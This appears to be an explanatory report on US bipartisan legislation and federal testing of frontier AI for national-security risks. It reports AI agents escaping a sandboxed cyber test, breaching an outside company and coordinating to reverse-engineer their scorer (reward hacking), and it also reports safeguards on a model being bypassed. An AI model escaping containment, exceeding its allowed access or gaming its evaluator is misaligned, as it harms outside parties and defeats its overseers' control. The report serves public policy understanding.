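# Bipartisan efforts in the US federal government to govern AI for national security

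## National security risks from AI and the powers of the federal government

Since 2024, Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress have jointly proposed laws to test, audit, restrict or halt the most capable AI systems. The White House has meanwhile built a largely voluntary system for overseeing them. Both efforts cover frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both respond to national security fears that these models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control. Many of the bills focus on "catastrophic risk", a risk of mass casualties or very large damage. The threshold varies by bill but is often more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

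### Four dangers

Federal proposals often begin with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and biological weapons are the clearest example of the risk. Much of the knowledge needed to make a dangerous pathogen is already published. Practical skill is scarcer, and when an experiment fails, a beginner cannot tell why. A chatbot trained on the scientific literature can suggest a likely cause from a description of the failed step and answer follow-up questions, much as an experienced colleague would. This help might let someone with a little training finish work they otherwise could not. The chatbot cannot supply equipment or materials, and researchers disagree about how much its advice adds to the danger.

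Cyberattacks rely on mistakes in software. Every large program contains some, and a few let an outsider crash a machine or take it over. An AI model can read a program's code, find such a mistake, write an "exploit" (code that takes advantage of it), and test and revise the exploit until it works. Until recently, few people had these skills, which limited the number of serious attacks. A House caucus warned in a briefing paper that AI tools have "drastically reduced the technical skills required for offensive cyber operations" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix mistakes first, so a rule that suppressed it would hinder them too.

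Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user. This can begin in training. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training process reinforces whatever earns a high score. Sometimes the model learns to earn the score by a method nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In a chatbot, the result may be a wrong answer that looks right. An AI agent, which carries out long tasks with software tools, can do more harm because the unintended method might be to break out of a test environment or tamper with records.

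Theft is a danger because a trained model is a file of numbers, called model weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. At two bytes per weight, a model with one trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A foreign intelligence service that copied the file could run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer could not recall the copy. Foreign adversaries can also get the same capability by training their own models on American chips or by downloading open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to use.

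### The federal government's tools

A statute is the strongest of these tools. Through one, Congress can impose duties on private companies, set penalties, create and fund an agency, and preempt (override) state laws on the same matter.

An executive order is a presidential instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue one in a day, but it relies on powers that the Constitution or a statute already grants. President Trump's order of January 23, 2025 on AI leadership, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, includes the usual limit that agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". A president can decline to use powers that may be available. As Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity does not compel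 companies to share information about their newest models.

Agencies can also write technical standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes them on subjects including weights and measures and encryption. Companies usually follow them by choice, but a standard becomes binding when a statute or contract requires it. NIST also includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models.

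The federal government can influence AI developers through what it buys. An agency can refuse to buy a model unless its developer has tested it or secured its weights. These conditions affect only companies that want federal business, and a developer can give up that business rather than comply.

Export controls require a government license to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers. The Commerce Department uses them to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. They can slow a foreign rival, but they place few limits on what an American developer does in its own data centers.

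### How a bill passes, and why the defense bill matters

Any member of Congress may introduce a bill, but most bills go no further than the committee that receives them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), this is because each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue, and its chair decides which ones get attention. A bill that does advance goes to a "markup", where members amend it and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

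A bill usually needs only a simple majority to pass the House. Passing the Senate is harder because opponents can delay a final vote indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster, unless three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 of its 100 members, votes to end debate. Both chambers must approve identical text before the president can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which Congress rarely achieves.

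Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will hold 56 Senate seats in 2027 (Phillips, 2026, *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate*). Even if all 56 vote together, they will need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature, which explains much of the interest in bipartisan bills. Democrats could try to abolish the filibuster, but *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) describes a party divided on the question. Bills expire at the end of the two-year Congress in which they are introduced, so sponsors must reintroduce any still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

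The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, offers a way around some of these obstacles. Congress has enacted one for 64 consecutive fiscal years through 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) partly attributes members' frequent use of the bill for unrelated measures to that record. A senator who dislikes one AI provision must weigh it against the rest of the bill. The service's companion *Defense Primer* (2025) on the bill's procedure explains that members of each chamber can also debate the final version but not amend it.

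An AI measure proposed for the annual defense authorization act can still fail. In the House, a member who offers an amendment touching another committee's subject typically needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving its claim to jurisdiction. The negotiators who reconcile the House and Senate versions can also drop a provision that one chamber has passed. Even so, AI measures have become law this way. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research, is one division of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021.

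### Training compute as a legal threshold

Several bills define frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

A standard approximation is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that become the weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model uses roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterward takes about four more per parameter, which brings the total to six.

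Dividing 10^26 by 6 gives about 1.67 × 10^25, so any model whose parameters multiplied by tokens exceed that figure crosses the line.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Hypothetical model A | 500 billion | 33.3 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 |
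| Hypothetical model B | 1 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 |

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 30,000 of them would need a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations. Few organizations can afford this. The threshold appeals to legislators largely because it therefore spares universities and small companies, and because a developer can work out before training starts whether the law will apply.

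Compute is still only a rough measure of danger. Better training methods get more capability out of each operation, so a model below the threshold today may match one that was above it two years ago. The basic count also doesn't reflect the capability a developer can add by training a small model on a large model's answers, or by letting a model spend more computing time on each answer after training.

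### Federal policy before 2025

The defense bill also produced the first major federal study of AI and security. The act for fiscal year 2019 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its final report, in March 2021, treated AI largely as a contest with China for which the United States was unprepared. On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, to make developers report safety-test results and security measures for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer published a "roadmap" that asked committees to write AI legislation and backed $32 billion a year in non-defense spending. A House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats published a report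 in December with more than 80 recommendations, which favored gradual regulation by existing agencies. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, and three days later ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. The reporting requirement ended with the order because the Defense Production Act had allowed Biden to ask for the reports, but no statute required them.

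### The events of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

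These are the company's claims about its own product, but the maintainers of all three programs have patched the flaws, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave it to eleven partner organizations and more than 40 others so they could repair their software. It also discussed the model with federal officials. No federal statute required any of this, and a competitor with a similar model could have chosen differently.

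In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks (OpenAI 2026). OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and was running the test in an environment that was supposed to have no direct access to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one piece of software that connected them to the outside, then worked through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet. OpenAI's first explanation was that the models were trying to get the test's solutions.

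Outside investigators later corrected that account. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept those answers as honest. This was reward hacking on a very large scale, and nothing about it suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI had told its models to hack, though not to hack anyone outside the test. More troubling for legislators, the company learned of the breach only about a week after it happened.

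OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that their models had broken out of tests and entered outside systems. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack ahead of a planned Senate investigation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

On September 8, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, according to Hajdari (2026), left the industry altogether. Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, posted that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. They were more an insider's warning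 than a new technical finding, but Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Within two days, unnamed sources were saying that the resignation was the main reason Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were discussing a safety bill, LaCasse writes. The July break-in had surely made such talks more likely. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, cited the escapes from testing when they formed an AI safety caucus, Smalley reports.

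The most recent episode concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank logins, private messages and government networks secret. On December 2, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. (The announcement calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term.) The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nonetheless urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics and was designed to withstand future quantum computers. NIST (2026), which sets the standards for it, said on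 December 3 that it remained confident in them.

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on December 3 that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to publish and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the public cannot yet judge how close the weaknesses come to a practical attack. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule.

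## The 2024 Senate plan for extreme risks

In April 2024, four senators proposed a federal system for overseeing frontier models that dealt only with extreme risks. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. That December, they and Democrat Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire turned the proposal into a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

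Romney had been worried since at least 2023. At an event in Utah that August, he repeated an unverifiable claim from a recent briefing that about 100 scientists could then recreate the smallpox virus, and that with AI a million people would be able to. In September, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, described a more concrete problem at a hearing of a subcommittee that Hassan chaired and on which Romney was the senior Republican. According to KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing*, Alstott told Romney that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI in their own fields, but that none had clear responsibility for an AI system likely to kill millions of people. The president could not easily fill this gap alone. LawAI concluded in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that a full system for tracking and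 licensing frontier models would almost certainly need a new statute.

### Which models and which threats

The Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) published the framework with a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. The framework covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. A model also had to be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in December, kept both conditions with small changes and added a third, that the model be available to users in the United States. It defined developers to include anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (retrained it on a smaller set of data), with no exception for minor changes.

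The senators acknowledged that AI might also spread disinformation, help fraudsters, worsen bias and threaten jobs, but left those problems to other legislation. They focused on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats because the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies had all warned about them, and because witnesses had told Congress that the government might lack the authority to respond. The bill added radiological threats. The plan was still much narrower than the 2023 framework of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would have extended licensing to uses such as facial recognition, according to Blumenthal's office.

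The framework's list of risks did not include loss of control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, welcomed the framework but made this omission its main criticism. MIRI (2024) argued that a model can do serious harm even when its user means well, and can do so during training or internal testing. It said developers should therefore test for dangerous independent behavior from the training stage onward.

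The sponsors did not take the advice. Their bill barred the new office from requiring tests for anything except CBRN and cyber risks, and left other dangers to a study every two years. It also defined deployment as giving someone access to a model outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore have run a test on its own network, like the one OpenAI's models broke out of in July 2026, without submitting the model for review.

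### Computing hardware

Under the framework, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report big purchases or heavy use for AI and identify their customers, especially foreign ones.

The bill required less. It made owners of the largest data centers report each facility's location and owner. The rule covered any site whose machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in training. A center of that size, working at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. But a center with only 30,000 of the same chips could reach the same total in a few months, and its owner did not have to report it.

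The bill would have required chip sellers and cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, to follow "know-your-customer" rules, similar to those for banks, when they dealt with foreign persons. They would have had to record the customer's name, internet address and ultimate owners, and where the customer would use the product, and to report customers or transactions that might endanger national security. The bill gave the office no power to block a sale, which remained a matter for export controls. A foreign buyer could apparently have avoided the checks by setting up an American subsidiary, because any company organized under American law counted as a US person.

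### Training

The framework would have required developers to notify the regulator before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four threats, and protect the model from theft. The senators did not propose requiring government approval for training runs, although some experts wanted licensing to start that early. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, had urged policymakers to consider licenses that apply throughout a system's life cycle.

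The December bill dropped the advance notice and instead required developers to follow two sets of standards and report on how they had done so. One set, from the new office, covered "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model produce something dangerous. The other, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, covered the protection of model weights. The office could arrange its own checks of the cybersecurity measures. It could fine a developer that ignored either set of standards, but it had no specific power to forbid a training run, however large.

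### Release

The senators changed their minds most about how to regulate the release of models. The April framework would have required a developer to get a tiered license before releasing a frontier model. The regulator might let a developer publish the weights of a low-risk model for anyone to download, but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use.

By December, the sponsors had dropped the license and the tiers. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes their new system as a "take-home test". The proposed office would first establish a "baseline risk", a measure of a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat without a frontier model. It would then design a test of how far a model raises that risk. A model that can diagnose why a beginner's experiment failed might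 raise it a good deal, while one that only repeats a textbook would add little.

The developer would run the test and send in the results. The head of the office could then open a review, ask for more material, and judge the results against a standard scoring guide. The review would have to finish within 90 days of the office accepting the developer's notice. If the model posed CBRN or cyber risks that the developer had not done enough to reduce, the office could prohibit its release, but would have to explain why. The developer could then fix the problem and ask for another review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Either step could take another 90 days.

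The sponsors promised "a presumption of approval". The bill contains no such clause but works roughly that way, because a model stays legal unless the office acts against it. The bill also doesn't expressly require a developer to wait for the review to end. The office might have closed that gap by regulation, and it would have needed to for open-weight models, since their release is irreversible. MIRI wanted regulators to judge open-weight models as if developers had never trained them to refuse requests, because users can easily remove the refusals.

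### The choice of regulator

The framework listed four candidates for the job. The bill chose Commerce but borrowed something from each of the others.

| Candidate | The senators' case for it | Its place in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Interagency body | Combines specialists from several agencies and keeps the agencies coordinated | Eight named agencies lend staff and help with reviews |
| Commerce Department | Already has NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls | Houses the new office |
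| Energy Department | Knows high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories and handles classified information | Helps write the red-teaming standards and lends staff |
| New agency | The risks do not fit within any existing agency's jurisdiction | The office has its own Senate-confirmed head |

The model for the interagency body was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Such a committee can draw on nuclear, biological and cyber experts without hiring them, but its members also answer to their own departments. A new agency would have had a single purpose, but Congress would have had to create it from scratch. The Department of Energy had the most experience with nuclear secrets and large computers. The Department of Commerce already dealt with the chip trade and, through NIST, with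 AI testing, so an office there could probably have started soonest. But Commerce also promotes American business, which might make it slow to prohibit an American company's most valuable product.

Romney worried more about expertise than about organizational structure. At the 2023 hearing, he said that 76-year-olds like him were not going to work out how to regulate AI, "because we can barely use our smartphones". The bill would have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would have helped it compete with AI companies for staff. It would also have authorized $50 million, although Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately.

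Under the bill, the office could fine violators up to $1 million a day, whether or not the violation was deliberate. Anyone who knowingly released a model that the office had prohibited faced up to ten years in prison. A developer that skipped the test altogether would never receive a prohibition, so it risked only the fine and a court order. The fine comes to at most $365 million a year, which a company spending billions on a model might decide to pay.

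### Objections and the sponsors' replies

MIRI supported the plan but expected its compute threshold to go out of date. It wrote that the compute needed to reach a given capability level halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 would need only about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold, to match a December 2024 model that took 10^26. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly.

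The senators had promised in April to reevaluate the threshold regularly. Under the bill, however, the Secretary of Commerce could only recommend a new definition to Congress, at least once every two years, and Congress would have had to pass another law to adopt it. By then, the compute needed to train an equally capable model could have halved three times. MIRI conceded that compute has one advantage as a measure, because nobody can know what a model will be able to do until after its training.

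Other critics opposed licensing itself. Americans for Prosperity had argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* (2023) that compliance costs would hinder competition and help China catch up. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which could afford a license more easily than a newcomer could. IBM also opposed licensing and wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works poorly for catastrophes because no company could pay for the deaths of a million people.

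The sponsors replied that new rules must not "bar new entrants", and the 10^26 threshold would have exempted almost every startup. Replacing the license with a time-limited review also partly met the objection. That change would have been less help to a well-funded challenger just over the threshold, which would have faced the same tests as Google without Google's experience of regulators.

IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, also told senators that she did not consider AI an existential risk. The senators' evidence of danger was incomplete. They cited several studies in which chatbots gave some help with weapons, but conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online. Still, they argued, a chatbot puts it all in one place for people with no expertise. They were also legislating for models that did not yet exist, so neither side could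 settle the matter with the models of 2024. The baseline test was the bill's best response to doubts about the danger, because it would have measured how much help each new model gave.

A more academic objection was to the comparison with medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration must approve before sale. Carpenter (2024) warned that a simple version of such a system would suit frontier models badly, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are. The bill illustrates the first problem, since developers often update a model after release and it does not specify when an updated version would need a new test.

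### The end of the bill and its influence

The sponsors introduced their bill on December 19, 2024, 15 days before that Congress ended. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and AIP's legislative tracker page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists no later action. The Center for AI Policy supported the bill but wrote in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) that it had come too late to pass, and called it a blueprint for 2025.

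The plan had lost momentum well before December. In its May roadmap, the working group that received the senators' letter had left legislation to the committees. Lazzaro (2024) wrote in *Senate AI group punts on regulation* that the group had "punted". In June, Romney told Roll Call that a law was unlikely that year "because we move as slow as molasses". He was also about to leave the Senate, so the bill would have needed a new lead sponsor in 2025. Trump's return then made political support harder to win. When he revoked the Biden order from which the senators had taken their threshold, the R Street Institute, a policy research group, welcomed a return to "a more open regulatory environment".

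Later bills reused several of the plan's features, including its threshold of 10^26 operations for defining a frontier model. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would keep a model off the market until its developer met the government's criteria, according to PYMNTS, and would fine developers $1 million a day for releasing one without complying, according to Reason (2025). However, it would put the program in the Energy Department and also cover loss of control. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act revived licensing, which Romney's group had abandoned. Lawmakers have also kept the focus on a short list of threats. In September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz described the bill he was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune as one about catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, Semafor reported.

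## The federal center that tests AI models

The office proposed in Romney's bill would have had the power to prohibit a model's release. The Commerce Department already had a much smaller body that tested frontier models when their developers agreed, but it lacked that power. It is part of NIST and is the only standing federal body set up to evaluate frontier models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until the fall of 2026.

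### From safety institute to standards center

The Commerce Department created the center in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, in a department statement on the institute's leadership, described the institute's work as writing safety guidelines, consulting business and civil society, and cooperating with allies. A bipartisan group of senators asked for $10 million for the institute in January 2024, but VentureBeat reported that it was unclear whether the request would succeed.

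The institute outlived Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, because it sat inside NIST, which has its own legal authority to research measurement and standards. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The center kept its national security work but took on a more nationalist mission: staff were to look for back doors in foreign AI systems and, according to *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The center went on testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to promoting AI.

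In the fall of 2026, the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The bills discussed below use the abbreviation CAISI.

### How the center gets access to models

Companies choose whether to let CAISI test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements, in August 2024 according to MeriTalk. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after their public release. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

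Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary chatbot will refuse to help make a nerve agent, so testing it shows only that the refusal works. Without the refusals, testers can measure how much the model could help someone who stole it or got around its safeguards.

NIST doesn't employ experts in every kind of weapon, so CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies who give feedback on evaluations and sometimes take part in them. The agreements also allow classified testing, which is sometimes necessary. For example, a serious test of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons needs an answer key, and the correct answers may be secret.

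For other subjects, the center works with private companies. In October 2026, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that the questions, such as how to carry out a synthesis, are realistic and have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. But a score on written questions is only indirect evidence of whether a beginner could succeed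 in a laboratory with a model's help. CAISI is seeking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring this kind of help, which researchers call "uplift".

The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

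### Three evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed published results are on Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without anyone's permission. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the weights that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June and ran the model on their own servers. They compared it with American models on several tests, and the scores below are percentages.

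| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits; public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software; public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (translating programs; private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science; public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, testers give the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and the model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The model earns credit in stages, from reproducing a crash up to running an attacker's own code.

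The two software tests show why a government might want private tests. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about six points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but by 36 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. The gap may be wider on PortBench because that test is harder, but models can also learn the answers to public tests during training. Z.ai had relied on standard coding tests when it ranked GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's best models.

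CAISI converts such scores into a time gap using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, an advantage of *d* points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91 percent chance. CAISI then finds the American model with the most similar ability and checks its release date.

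By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the American frontier overall and about four months behind in cyber capability. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran its own tests and put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. The estimate is more credible because two governments' tests agree. Policymakers can use it to judge roughly how soon after a closed American model gains a dangerous ability anyone might be able to download a model that has it.

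GLM-5.2's safeguards were patchy. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without a malicious explanation. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These results understate how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

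The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a week after the model's release and before the planned release of its weights. Testers had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had planted an attack route, so success shows only that a model can take over a small, poorly defended system once it has a way in.

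This evaluation also shows how much testing depends on access to the model. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, and that estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

In its newest evaluation, published on September 17, CAISI ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested the model separately for Anthropic and got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in that conclusion, which is a good reason for the government to test models too.

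### What the center lacks without a statute

No law requires the Commerce Department to keep CAISI, so the center has had to rely on supporters to stay open. In February 2025, they feared that the administration would close it after reports of coming layoffs at NIST. Most of the center's staff were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. Abolishing it "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive", Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025). The center survived because of pressure from Congress, support in the technology industry and the staff's technical skills, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025).

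Its leadership has been just as unstable. In April 2026, the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and reportedly pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). In November, the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

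The White House can also decide what the center publishes. In June 2026, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's latest AI order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In August, members of Congress began asking about the lack of reports. NIST lists the center's evaluations of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 and new guidance on handling incidents during training, so the Associated Press overstated the pause when it wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". But all three models are Chinese, so the public has learned much more from the center about foreign models than about the American ones it tests under its agreements.

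CAISI also cannot make a company cooperate. A developer that has signed no agreement can release a model without showing it to the center, and one that dislikes the testing can presumably stop taking part.

### Bipartisan bills to put the center in law

Congress first tried to write the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, into law with the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024. The bill's sponsors were Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. It would have had the institute develop tests and voluntary standards. It also called for testing facilities shared with the Energy Department's national laboratories, prize competitions, and a coalition of allied countries to set AI standards. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it expired in January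 2025.

The idea remained popular with both parties. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would make the center permanent as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Members disagreed about money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the issue to endanger the bill.

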